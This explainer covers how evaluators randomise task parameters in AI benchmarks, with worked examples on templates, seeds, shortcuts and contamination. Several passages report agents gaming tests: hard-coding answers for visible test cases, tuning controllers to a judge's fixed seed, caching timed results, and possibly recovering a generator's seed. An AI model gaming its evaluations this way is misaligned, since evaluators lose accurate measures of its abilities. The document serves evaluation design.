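# Randomised task parameters in AI evaluations

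## What a randomised evaluation is and what it is meant to show

A randomised evaluation tests an AI system by changing some details of a task, such as its numbers, names or layout, each time the system faces it, and checking whether the system still succeeds. The usual kind of test, a benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. GSM8K, for example, consists of about 8,500 word problems in grade-school arithmetic, and a language model's score is the share of final answers it gets right. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some phenomenon. For GSM8K, that phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, which matters more than the problems themselves.

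Language models learn from text, much of it from the internet, so the questions and answers in a fixed public benchmark can end up in their training data. A model may then answer correctly because it has seen the question before. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) addressed this by rewriting part of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, as small programs that produce endless new versions of each question. They argued that a model that solves the questions by reasoning should do as well on the new versions as on the originals.

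### The terms, and an example

A simple test question is how much a shop charges for *n* boxes at *p* pounds each, with *d* per cent off. For 4 boxes at £25 each and 10 per cent off, the answer is £90.

The question is a *task*, meaning a piece of work that an evaluator sets, with a way of judging the result. Its *parameters* are *n*, *p* and *d*, the features that the evaluator can set to different values. (A name or a position on a screen can be a parameter too.) The *template* is the question with its parameters left open, together with a rule for computing the right answer:

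bill = *n* × *p* × (1 − *d*/100)

Filling in every parameter gives an *instance*. If the published question uses 4 boxes at £25 with 10 per cent off, that is the *reference instance*. An instance that differs from it only in the values, such as 7 boxes at £25 with 10 per cent off, is a *variant*. The *variant gap* is the score on the reference instances minus the score on their variants.

A *generator* is the program that draws the values and writes the instances with their answers. It draws each value from a *range*, which specifies the permitted values and how often each comes up. For example, *d* might be any multiple of 5 from 5 to 50, all equally likely. Even modest ranges give thousands of different shop questions. The generator starts from a *seed*, a number that determines every value it draws.

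The *structure* is whatever stays the same across all instances. It includes the formula, which the evaluator wants the model to know, and any other regularity that the generator leaves in place. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates by marking the variables, the values each could take and the conditions they had to meet together. A common condition was divisibility, so that the answer would be a whole number. This is sensible for school arithmetic, but it means that a model could reject any fractional result without understanding the question.

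A *shortcut* is a way to score that works only because some parameter or part of the task's structure is fixed, predictable or exposed. The term comes from machine learning, where *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. *Contamination* occurs when benchmark material, or something closely related to it, reaches the model in training or during the test.

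A model might multiply the number of boxes by the price and then always by 0.9, whatever the discount. On the reference instance it correctly answers 90. If the evaluator draws a new *n* and a new *p* a hundred times, the model is right every time. Its error appears only when *d* changes. With 20 per cent off, the reference bill is £80, but the model still answers 90. So an evaluator can randomise a task heavily and still miss an error by leaving one parameter fixed.

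This can happen in a real generator. One MATH problem asks for the probability that the two E's are not adjacent after the letters of SIXTEEN are randomly shuffled. For a word of *L* letters with exactly two E's, the answer is (*L* − 2)/*L*, here 5/7. The generator that Srivastava and colleagues wrote for this problem varies the length of the string but always includes exactly two E's. GPT-4 solved the original but only one of three new instances, so the test did reveal a weakness. However, a model that had learned the two-E formula would pass every instance, even if it couldn't handle a word with three E's.

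### Three ways to exploit a fixed value

The model that always multiplies by 0.9 has not memorised anything in the ordinary sense, and its failure is worth distinguishing from two others that produce the same perfect score.

The simplest is recall, in which the model has seen the shop question with its answer and reproduces the 90. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines memorisation narrowly, as near-exact retrieval of a sequence seen before, which typically survives only small changes to the surface of the question. Researchers can produce it deliberately. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes pretraining small models, of up to 344 million parameters (here the internal weights of a network, not features of a task), on text containing varying numbers of copies of the MATH test set. Scores rose with the number of copies, and the gains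 came from memorisation rather than general improvement at mathematics. Changing any parameter will expose pure recall, provided that the answer changes too. Five boxes at £20 with 10 per cent off also cost £90, so a model that had merely stored the number would pass that variant. To prevent this in *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had annotators modify 279 hard MATH problems so that each had a different answer from its original.

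It is harder to catch a model applying a rule that holds only at the old value, because the model does work through each instance. Huang and colleagues found that some models from early 2025 did this. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and three are picked at random. The task is to find the probability that the three sat in consecutive seats, which is 1/12. In the modified problem, the three give presentations in a specific order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the modified problem in half of 20 trials. In about a third of its failures, it treated the new condition as the old one, followed the old reasoning and arrived at 1/12.

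Hard-coding needs a different setting, where the model writes a program and can see some of the tests that the program must pass. The model can then add a line that returns 90 whenever the input is 4, 25 and 10. It takes the answer from the test while it works, so it needs no earlier exposure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) is a benchmark for this and similar tricks. Its coding agents (models that can edit and run files) work in a folder that contains most of the test cases, while the researchers hold back a random 30 per cent, up to ten cases, without telling the agents.

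How often models hard-code answers when they can seems to depend a good deal on the setting. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a study of coding agents that could see their tests, reports only two cases across all its problems, languages and models, both from GPT-5.5 on the same problem. The model had produced a nearly correct rule, then added an exact-match exception for one visible test that contradicted it. Such a program would also pass most fresh instances, failing only on those drawn from the part of the problem that the rule gets wrong.

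### The argument from variants to skill

A score alone does not establish a skill. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) write the general form of the argument as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of some models F, together with assumptions A, implies an inference I. Much of the argument depends on the assumptions, which often go unstated. For a randomised evaluation, the argument runs roughly as follows.

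1. *Same skill.* Every variant requires the skill that the evaluator wants to measure, as the original does.
2. *Equal difficulty.* The variants are, on average, as hard as the original.
3. *No other route.* The model cannot learn the variants' values or answers except by doing the task.
4. *Conclusion.* If the score holds on the variants, the model has the skill, at least over the range tested. If the score falls, the original score owed something to values that used to be fixed.

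Freiesleben and Zezulka compare such steps to the spans of a bridge, since the failure of any one can bring down the inference. If the second premise fails because the variants are harder, a model that hasn't memorised the answers appears to have done so. If the third fails, a model without the skill appears to have it. A failure of the first can lead to either error.

The first premise fails when a parameter value removes the skill being tested. At *d* = 0 the shop question no longer involves a discount, even though its wording is unchanged, so a generator that often draws zero is often testing multiplication. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general requirement that a score supports a claim about a capability only if the test keeps that capability necessary for success. The premise also fails when a small edit makes a problem require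 something new. Huang and colleagues made two modified versions of each problem, keeping the edits as small as they could. The original method still solves the first version but not the second. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94 per cent on the originals, 95 per cent on the first set and 78 per cent on the second. The result on the first set makes it hard to believe that memorised values caused the fall for this model, though someone who had only the second set and mistook it for ordinary variants would have drawn that conclusion. Part of the fall came from harder mathematics and part from applying old methods where they no longer worked.

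The second premise is easy to violate by accident. A question asking for the bill on 37 boxes at £48.60 with 17.5 per cent off takes the same steps as before, but the arithmetic is much harder and the answer, £1,483.515, is not a whole number of pence. Bean and colleagues point to a related problem in exams such as AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so results on the original questions would not predict results on larger numbers.

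In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that accuracy fell on their variants for all 25 models they tested, though the fall was negligible for some, and took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns from training. They had chosen number ranges close to those of the original questions in order to test logic and not arithmetic. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) found that the numbers were still shifted modestly towards larger values. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the widest gap between two cumulative distributions on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.12. Of the 20 open-weight models they re-tested, only 8 showed a statistically significant change in accuracy under the original prompt. Allowing for the size of the numbers accounted for half of these changes, so for those models the fall is no longer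 good evidence of memorised questions.

The third premise is less safe than it looks, because a model that has never seen a new question may still have trained on similar ones. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, distinguish exact duplicates of a test item from semantic duplicates, which have the same underlying logic but different wording. They trained Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on duplicates of one half of MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the half that the model had not seen. Accuracy on a related benchmark, TrueDetective, did not change, but this comparison is weak because the model was near chance there to begin with.

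Whether this undermines the premise depends on what the evaluator claims. A model that has practised on ten thousand shop questions may well be able to work out discounted bills, and there is no problem if the evaluator claims only that. But fresh shop questions cannot support a claim about arithmetic reasoning in general, however many the generator produces.

A model can also infer the answer from how the generator builds the task. Shao and colleagues constructed an example in causal discovery, where the solver gets data on a set of variables and must work out which ones influence which. The generator produced new data each time but always listed causes before their effects, so the order revealed the direction of every link. A method that considered only earlier variables as possible causes of later ones scored 0.639, against 0.018 without that restriction. An agent that can run code may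 even recover the generator's seed.

### Repeated measurements, and what the seed fixes

Randomisation also has a use largely unrelated to cheating, which is to measure how much a model's performance varies across versions of the same problem. Repeating a fixed question shows only how much the model's answers vary on that exact wording, whereas a template can generate as many versions as the evaluator has the resources to run. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew 50 instances from each of their 100 templates, producing 50 parallel versions of the same 100-question test. For one model, Gemma2-9B, the best and worst scores differed by more than 12 points. Some of that spread is ordinary sampling error, which is not small on a 100-question test, but a single published score would not have shown the spread at all.

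An evaluator who generates task instances at random also knows how they were sampled, and so can check whether they are independent draws from a single population, a standard assumption when generalising from a sample. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that nobody can test this assumption directly for a collection such as ImageNet, whose images came from web searches. With a generator, the population is whatever the generator can produce, and the statistics alone do not support claims beyond it.

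Scores on several versions of a problem can be combined in different ways, and the choice affects the result. Srivastava and colleagues counted a problem as solved only if the model got the original and all three fresh versions right. By that measure, accuracy fell by 58 to 80 per cent relative to the original score for the models they tested, though better prompting would probably shrink the gap. The measure is harsh, because a model that gets any version right nine times in ten, independently, gets all four right only about 66 per cent of the time, and so shows a gap of 27 per cent without having memorised any answers. That could not explain a fall of 80 per cent, but it means that a slightly unreliable model would show some gap even without memorisation.

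Computers normally make these random draws with pseudo-random generators, which apply a fixed calculation to the seed, then to the result, and so on. For example, a simple generator might multiply the last number by 5, add 3, and keep the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from 7, its output always begins 6, 1, 8, 11. Real generators use far more elaborate calculations and their output looks patternless, but the seed still determines it completely.

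Evaluators want this property because it lets two laboratories set identical instances by sharing one number, and lets anyone re-run a disputed result. It also means that anyone with both the generator and the seed can work out the "unknown" values of a test. Srivastava and colleagues derived their seeds from the name of the month, such as "Dec-2023", combined with a fingerprint of the original question's text. Both are easy to guess or look up, so the secrecy of their future instances depends on the generator's code, which they said they would never publish.

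## Choosing which parameters to vary

A model that always takes 10 per cent off passes every version of the shop question in which the discount stays at 10 per cent. Which parameters vary therefore determines which shortcuts a test can reveal. The parameters that cause trouble are usually those that nobody noticed were constant. An evaluator can look for them as follows.

1. Write down the capability claim that the score should support, in a sentence precise enough to be wrong.
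2. List everything that stays constant across the task set, including how the evaluator runs and scores the tasks.
3. Sort the list into features that should change the answer, features that should not, and features that define the task.
4. Leave alone the features that define the task. Vary the rest, one at a time and then together.

### Sorting the constants

Suppose the claim is that a model can work out a bill with a percentage discount, and the evaluator has forty shop questions that differ only in the number of boxes and the price. Some of what they have in common sorts like this:

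| Constant feature | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The discount is 10 per cent | Should change the answer | A different discount gives a different bill |
| The goods are boxes | Should not change the answer | Four lamps at £25 cost the same as four boxes |
| The price comes before the discount in the text | Should not change the answer | The bill does not depend on the order of the sentence |
| The discount is a percentage | Defines the task | Taking a fixed £10 off needs only subtraction |

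A feature's class can change when the claim changes. If the claim were that a model can add VAT to a British bill, the rate would define the task, because knowing that the standard rate is 20 per cent is part of that skill. A variant with a rate of 13 per cent would have to state the rate, and would then test only the arithmetic. If two people who know the subject put a feature in different classes, the claim is probably too vague, and rewriting it takes less work before any variants are built than after.

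Listing the parameters is harder than sorting them. A constant value is easy to spot by reading a few instances side by side, but a constant relation between values is easy to miss when the values themselves all vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a paper on systems that learn the wrong goal from correct feedback, gives a toy example in which an assistant learns to book flights by watching a user, Alice. The assistant rates each flight by a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night, and looks for weights that reproduce her choices. Alice chooses twice between a non-stop night flight, a one-stop night flight and a one-stop day flight. They cost 7, 4 and 8 the first time and 8, 5 and 7 the second, and she picks the non-stop flight both times.

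Alice's true weights, −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night, reproduce both of her choices. So do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which favour expensive flights at night. Prices varied, but Alice always chose the only non-stop flight on the list, so her dislike of stops was enough to explain both choices. The assistant's error could persist through any number of further examples in which she chose the only non-stop flight. It would appear as soon as the list contained two non-stop flights at different prices.

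Some constants lie outside the task's wording. In their audit of agent benchmarks, Shao and colleagues group shortcuts by where they enter the test: publicly available answers, files or settings that the agent can read, the generator, the grader's responses, and the scoring procedure. These groups make a useful checklist of places to look. In one case they constructed, the test scored the agent's program on speed, running it a few times to warm up and then timing it on the same inputs. The program stored its results during the warm-up, so the timed run measured only a lookup, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Drawing new inputs for every test would not have helped, because the warm-up and the timed run would still have used the same ones.

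### A coin that was always at the end

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game designed to measure how well agents trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) cope with levels they have not seen. A character starts at the far left, must get past fixed and moving obstacles, and earns a reward only by collecting a coin. A program generates each level from a seed, so the supply is practically unlimited. The levels vary widely in difficulty, but the coin is always at the far right.

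Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels of this kind and then moved the coin to a random reachable spot. The agents still handled the levels competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Testing them on new levels with the coin in its usual place would never have revealed this, because running to the end and fetching the coin earn the same reward there. If the claim is that an agent has learned to collect coins, the coin's position should change the answer (here, the agent's route), but the generator never varied it.

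The score on the new levels needs careful interpretation, because an agent that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues estimated how often by making the coin invisible to the agent. A later paper named after the game, *CoinRun* (2023), gives figures for a similar experiment. Its agent, trained on 100,000 levels, got the moved coin 59.13 per cent of the time, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the difference of 3.63 points may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. An evaluator should work out what the shortcut alone would score on the variants. For example, if the discount in the shop question is equally likely to be any multiple of 5 from 5 to 50, a model that always takes off 10 per cent will get one variant in ten right.

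Langosco and colleagues also varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed at random. Doing this in just 2 per cent of levels greatly reduced the failures, and higher shares reduced them further. Developers can therefore reduce the failures by adding a few such levels, but evaluators may be unable to tell whether a finished agent was trained on any. Two agents with the same score on the original levels may behave very differently once the coin moves if only one of them was.

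A little variation in a parameter isn't always enough to stop agents from relying on its usual value. In a maze game where an agent had to find a piece of cheese, researchers first kept the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it at random within a region around that corner, varying the region's size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using its usual location as a guide until the region was quite large.

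In another of their games, agents earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each one. The training levels always had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When the researchers reversed the ratio, half the keys became useless, but the agents still went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests. Someone who listed the game's constants by looking at one object at a time would have missed this ratio.

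### Games that always played out the same way

The Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, had no source of randomness, and neither did the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of its games that researchers use to compare learning agents. Each game began in the same state, and the same moves always led to the same result. An agent could therefore score well by replaying a memorised sequence of moves without looking at the screen.

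*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado et al., 2017) measured how much this helped an algorithm called the Brute. The Brute stores the sequences of moves it has tried, and their outcomes, in a tree. It follows the best sequence found so far and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In an earlier comparison under a different protocol, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

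Their remedy, *sticky actions*, makes the controls slightly unreliable. At each step there is a 25 per cent chance that the game repeats the previous move instead of the agent's new one. If a memorised sequence never contains the same move twice in a row, the chance that its first 10 moves are all executed as planned is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6 per cent, and for 30 moves it is about 1 in 5,600. An agent that watches the screen can respond when a move fails to register.

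Machado and colleagues ran the Brute and two ordinary learning methods on five games, both with and without sticky actions. The table gives average scores for the Brute and for DQN, a neural network that learns to play from the screen.

| Game | Brute, fixed | Brute, sticky | DQN, fixed | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
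| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

In Asterix and Space Invaders, the fixed version ranked the Brute, a memoriser, above DQN, a network that had learned to play, and sticky actions reversed the order. DQN's score never fell by more than 11 per cent. The other learning method, which used hand-designed features of the screen, lost up to 19 per cent, so a fall under sticky actions is not always a sign of memorisation. These results also don't suggest that researchers' published agents had been memorising. Researchers built the Brute to exploit the fixed games, and DQN's steady scores are evidence that it had not depended on them in the same way.

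The most obvious parameter to vary would have been the starting position, and other researchers had tried it. One method begins each game with a random number of steps in which the agent does nothing. Another starts from a random point in a game that a human has played. But both leave everything after the start fully predictable, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well under them. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect. Later starting points also make scores hard to compare, because a player who joins a game of Pong late can't reach the 21 points available in a full game. The memoriser exploited the fixed link between moves and results, so that link was the thing to vary.

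### Regularities in the generator and the grader

The causal-discovery task that Shao and colleagues constructed had a similar fault because it always listed causes before their effects. Using that order could raise the score from 0.018 to 0.639 because it removed the hard part of the task. When two variables rise and fall together, the solver normally has to work out which one causes the other. Ten variables can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and the generator always supplied a correct order. The solver only had to check which earlier variables helped to predict each one, which is an ordinary regression problem.

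The order of a table's columns should not change the answer, since the causes are the same in any order. Shuffling the columns fixes the problem. But an evaluator who hadn't listed column order as a constant would probably not have noticed the problem afterwards, because methods for causal discovery routinely make assumptions about structure and the submitted code looked like it was doing the same. The case was constructed, so it shows how much a solver gained by using the regularity, but not how often agents would find it unaided.

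Agents found a fixed seed while ByteDance was developing its benchmark of long tasks. *EdgeBench* (2026), by Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, describes 134 tasks on which agents work for at least 12 hours, submitting their work to a hidden judge and improving it in response to the scores. In one task, the agent wrote a controller for a simulated two-legged walker. The task was meant to measure how well the controller walks on average over many episodes, but the judge at first ran a single episode with the same seed every time. One agent's controller scored 301.5 on that episode but averaged only about 12 over 100 episodes that the agent ran locally. Another agent tuned a small hand-written controller directly against the judge's scoring formula.

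These figures come from checks during development, not from the benchmark's official results, and the developers have since moved such tasks to several hidden seeds. They still illustrate how repeated submissions make it more harmful to hold a parameter constant. An agent with hours of attempts and a score after each submission can search for a controller that suits only the judge's episode, whereas it would need luck to find one in a single attempt.

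Varying the seed does not help if the evaluator then keeps only the best result. In another EdgeBench task, based on the dungeon game NetHack, an agent removed a fixed seed because more variable results gave it a better chance of a lucky high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484. The rule for combining scores therefore belongs on the list of constants too.

A test with a long list of constants can still be useful, because models often leave shortcuts unused. Shao and colleagues describe a sorting task that timed a program five times on the same array of 50 million numbers. The program could have stored the sorted array after the first run, but the agent in their audit wrote a genuine sorting program. How often constants matter in practice is an open question. *Goal Misgeneralization* calls for research on what fraction of the features that stay fixed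 in training cause failures when they vary, and notes that many of its own examples provide little evidence about this because the researchers designed them to fail.

### What to vary first, and in what combination

If the budget is too small to vary every constant on a long list, it makes sense to start with those that a model could most easily exploit to score well. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn a substitute goal when it is easier to learn than the intended one, for example because it depends on simpler features. Before testing any model, an evaluator can look for such shortcuts by writing the simplest program that uses only the constant, such as one that multiplies every bill by 0.9 or runs to the right in every level. If the program scores well on the original tasks, that constant should be among the first to vary. The check takes little work, but it covers only the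 shortcuts that the evaluator has thought of.

Changing one feature at a time shows which one a model relied on. In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. Moving the coin showed that something was wrong, but could not show whether agents that ignored it were heading for the wall or for the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues therefore made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went straight through and kept moving right, so the wall had apparently not been its target. By contrast, the critic, a part of the same system that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave its highest estimate just before the wall.

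Changing one parameter at a time can also miss a shortcut if the model has another to fall back on. Suppose a model recalls the answer to the published shop question, £90, whenever it recognises either the shop's name or the order of the sentences. If the evaluator changes only one of these, the model recognises the other and answers £90, which is still correct because neither change affects the right answer. The model fails only when both change at once.

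Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since 10 features that can each be original or changed give 1,024 versions. A reasonable compromise is to test 11 new versions, one for each feature changed alone and one with all 10 changed. If the score falls much further on the last version than the single changes would suggest, the evaluator can restore features in groups until the score recovers. Part of the fall may come from added difficulty, because several changes that are harmless alone can make a question confusing together.

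### When a change alters the skill

Some constants are part of the skill in the claim, so an evaluator can't simply vary everything. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. This is a failure if the claim is that the agent finds lines, but a success if the claim is that it finds yellow objects. Both descriptions had always fit the same object in training, so the agent's rewards did not favour one over the other. An evaluator who had not written down the claim beforehand could therefore report a success or a failure.

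A similar objection applies to sticky actions. In the Atari game Q*bert, one wrong move can send the character off the edge of a pyramid and lose it a life. If the evaluator replaced some of the agent's moves with random ones, a good player would have to keep away from edges, which is a different skill from playing the normal game. Machado and colleagues chose sticky actions partly to limit this problem, because an agent can cancel a repeated move by choosing to do nothing before it reaches the edge. They also required that the change not hurt methods that had never relied on the games being fixed, and DQN's scores suggest that they came close. However, *Dopamine* (2018), which describes a software framework for this kind of research, found that sticky actions typically lowered the scores of two ordinary learning agents, DQN and Rainbow, though Rainbow still came out ahead. Sticky actions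 therefore seem to make some games harder, and scores with them are not directly comparable to scores without them. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) avoided mixing the two by using the 25 per cent setting in all its experiments.

Renaming is a common way to disguise a familiar task, but it needs the same care. An evaluator can swap names freely in school arithmetic problems. But if they replace "sodium" with an invented word in a chemistry question, the question no longer tests what the model knows about sodium.

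An evaluator can check a doubtful change by trying it on a solver known to be competent, such as a person who knows the subject or a program that computes the answer correctly. If that solver also does worse, the change has altered the task or made it harder, and a model's lower score on the same variants is weak evidence of a shortcut. DQN's results served roughly this purpose in the Atari experiments. The evaluator may still want to know how well a model does on the altered task, for instance with fixed discounts as well as percentage ones. Those results need a separate claim and a separate score, because an average would hide which kind of discount the model had trouble with.

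## Generating variants and setting how far they range

Once an evaluator has chosen which parameters to vary, the next step is to write a generator that produces the variants. For the shop question this takes only a few lines of code, but small choices in that code can greatly change a model's score. A model that always takes off 10 per cent can score 25 per cent or 95 per cent, depending on how often the discount differs from its usual 10 per cent.

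### From template to instances

The generator starts from the template and a *solver*, the part of the program that computes the right answer. For the shop question, the solver is the one-line formula for the bill. The evaluator then sets the ranges. If *n* runs from 3 to 10, *p* runs from £10 to £50 in steps of £5, and *d* is 10, 20, 30 or 40, there are 8 × 9 × 4 = 288 instances, including the reference instance of 4 boxes at £25 with 10 per cent off.

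The next step is to add constraints that keep the instances sensible. These ranges already exclude a zero discount, and every bill is a multiple of 50p. However, six other instances share the reference answer of £90 (for example, 5 boxes at £30 with 40 per cent off), so a model could get them right by recalling that answer. Discarding those six leaves 281 variants.

Constraints that link several parameters also change how often each value appears. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reprint a GSM-Symbolic template in which a cook peels shrimps and then sautés them in batches. If she peels 6 a minute and each batch of 30 takes 10 minutes to sauté, 90 shrimps take 90/6 + (90/30) × 10 = 45 minutes. The total must be divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size. The total runs from 60 to 200 in tens, the peeling rate from 4 to 15, and the batch size from 20 to 50 in fives.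 These ranges give 1,260 combinations, but only 131 meet both conditions. Totals of 110, 130, 170 and 190 never occur, while 120 and 180 make up almost a third of the valid combinations. A generator that draws every value at random and starts again whenever a condition fails will reproduce this uneven distribution, so counting the values in its output is more reliable than reading the ranges in the code.

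### Computing and checking the answers

In harder subjects the solver is most of the work. Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*, built a benchmark of university-level algebra and calculus from 100 original problems. They inserted letters into each problem by hand and worked out the general answer. For example, ∫*x*²*e*ˣ d*x* = *e*ˣ(*x*² − 2*x* + 2) becomes

∫*x*²*e*^(*Fx*) d*x* = *e*^(*Fx*)(*F*²*x*² − 2*Fx* + 2)/*F*³

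Setting *F* = 1 gives the original problem. Any other positive number gives a new instance, and the generator computes the answer by substituting that value for *F*. Programs used this method to expand the 100 problems into 35,368.

Existing algebra software does not reliably solve the variants. SymPy, a widely used package, solved all 100 originals but only 39.2 per cent of the full set, and WolframAlpha returned a wrong answer to a lettered version of one limit. Deriving answers from the template avoids this problem, but a mistake in the general formula carries over to every instance. Answer keys written by hand have errors too. Shalyt and colleagues cite error rates of up to 5 to 10 per cent in existing mathematics benchmarks, and one integral they took from an earlier benchmark had a coefficient of 1/7 in its accepted answer where 1/8 was correct. An evaluator can check the formula by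 solving some instances a different way, including some at the extremes of the ranges. For the shop question, that could mean adding up the boxes one at a time and then subtracting the discount.

The grader also has to recognise correct answers in an unexpected form. The answer to one ASyMOB problem is ½√*x*, but the program Mathematica gives the equivalent *e*^(½(log *x* − 2 log 2)). The benchmark's grader first tries to simplify the difference between the submitted answer and the reference answer to zero. It also substitutes random numbers for the letters five times and checks that the results agree to within 0.002 per cent. An answer passes if either check succeeds.

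Variants written by a language model need more checking, because the model may have changed the problem. In Golsefid (2026), *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, a language model rewrote the 100 problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Automatic checks then tested whether each rewrite kept the important numbers, and for most kinds of rewriting a language model judged whether it kept the meaning. Of 5,673 candidates, 4,473 passed. Without the checks, about one in five variants in the test would have had a defect, or something the checks took for one.

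Human review doesn't catch everything either. For *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) had two people review every variant in their published sets, yet one problem in their error analysis seems ambiguous. In the plainer version, Arjun brings $1,100, buys 4 crackers at $0.25 and some pretzels at $1, and gets $11 in change, so he bought 1,088 pretzels. In the other, Priya "spent $1100" on similar goods, "ending up with 1% of her money as change". If she brought $1,100, the answer is again 1,088, presumably the intended answer. If she spent $1,100, the answer is 1,099. Singh and colleagues describe the percentage version as often harder for models, and the ambiguity may explain part of the difficulty.

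### Filling in the grading criteria

Some tasks have many correct values to check. PARAMETR-Bench, a framework that an experimental particle physicist built in 2026 to test agents on scientific data analysis, handles this by generating the grading criteria along with the data. A seed and a difficulty level determine both the images, tables and text the agent receives and the true values it never sees.

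Criteria written for one dataset would be wrong for the next, so PARAMETR-Bench stores *metarubrics*, which are criteria with blanks. One requires the model being tested to find the redshift of a given galaxy (a measure of how much its light has stretched on the way to Earth), or a value within a given interval. The framework fills the blanks from the table of true values. For one galaxy, the finished criterion requires a redshift of 0.02978, or anything between 0.02928 and 0.03028. A language model then marks each criterion as passed or failed.

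This keeps the criteria consistent with the data, but a bug in the generator will now affect both. The error could go unnoticed, because the two will still agree and nobody reviews the instances one by one. A fixed tolerance can also make smaller redshifts easier to get right, if a model's errors grow with the size of the quantity. The interval above extends 0.0005 either side of the true value, which is 1.7 per cent of that redshift but 2.7 per cent of the redshift of another galaxy in the same example, at 0.01831.

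A trial run with a capable model can reveal problems that reading the code does not. In a PARAMETR-Bench task on particle physics, the agent is meant to read the layout of a detector from an image. On one seed, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked out the layout from the data without ever opening the image. The developer hadn't foreseen that a simplification in the task made this possible. The solution is legitimate physics, but it doesn't show that the model can read the image.

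### Difficulty levels need testing

PARAMETR-Bench has easy, medium and hard settings, which differ in the amount of noise, the size of the dataset and similar features. The developer designed them so that a person would find the easy setting easier, then tested them on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using four tasks and two seeds. Both models did worst on hard, but scores were higher on medium than on easy.

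With only two seeds, this could be chance. Or what makes a task hard for people may not make it hard for models. The developer suggests a third possibility, that each mistake counts for less in a large dataset. If redshifts carry a fixed number of points, one mistake loses a third of them in a dataset of 3 galaxies but only a thirtieth in a dataset of 30. This would lower the average score on easy tasks only if the model made roughly the same number of mistakes whatever the size of the dataset. A model that gets one galaxy in ten wrong loses a tenth of the points on average in both cases, though its scores vary more on the easy tasks.

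Shalyt and colleagues had a different problem with levels. Some of their variants contain one inserted letter and others up to five, and those with more letters should be harder. But only 7 of the 100 original problems had room for five letters, and these were already easier than average, with models solving them 86.6 per cent of the time, against 73.9 per cent for all the originals. The variants with three or four letters also came disproportionately from easy problems, which may explain why most models did slightly better on them than the trend suggested. Comparing levels built from the same original problems avoids this.

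A label such as "hard" is therefore a prediction, and the evaluator should test it on several models before using it to interpret a score. The order of difficulty may differ between models. Most models in ASyMOB did better with one complicated insertion than with several simple ones, but some did not.

### How often a value should change

Even a correct generator can fail to expose a shortcut if it rarely departs from the usual value. If all four discounts are equally likely, the model that always multiplies by 0.9 scores 25 per cent. If *d* differs from 10 in only 5 per cent of instances, the same model scores 95 per cent and appears able to apply discounts correctly. In both cases the evaluator can accurately say that the number of boxes, the price and the discount were randomised.

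More generally, let *q* be the share of instances in which the discount changes, *a* the model's accuracy at the usual discount, and *b* its accuracy at the others. Then

score = (1 − *q*)*a* + *qb*

The score gap between a model that can handle new discounts and one that can't is at most 5 points when *q* = 0.05, but can reach 75 points when *q* = 0.75.

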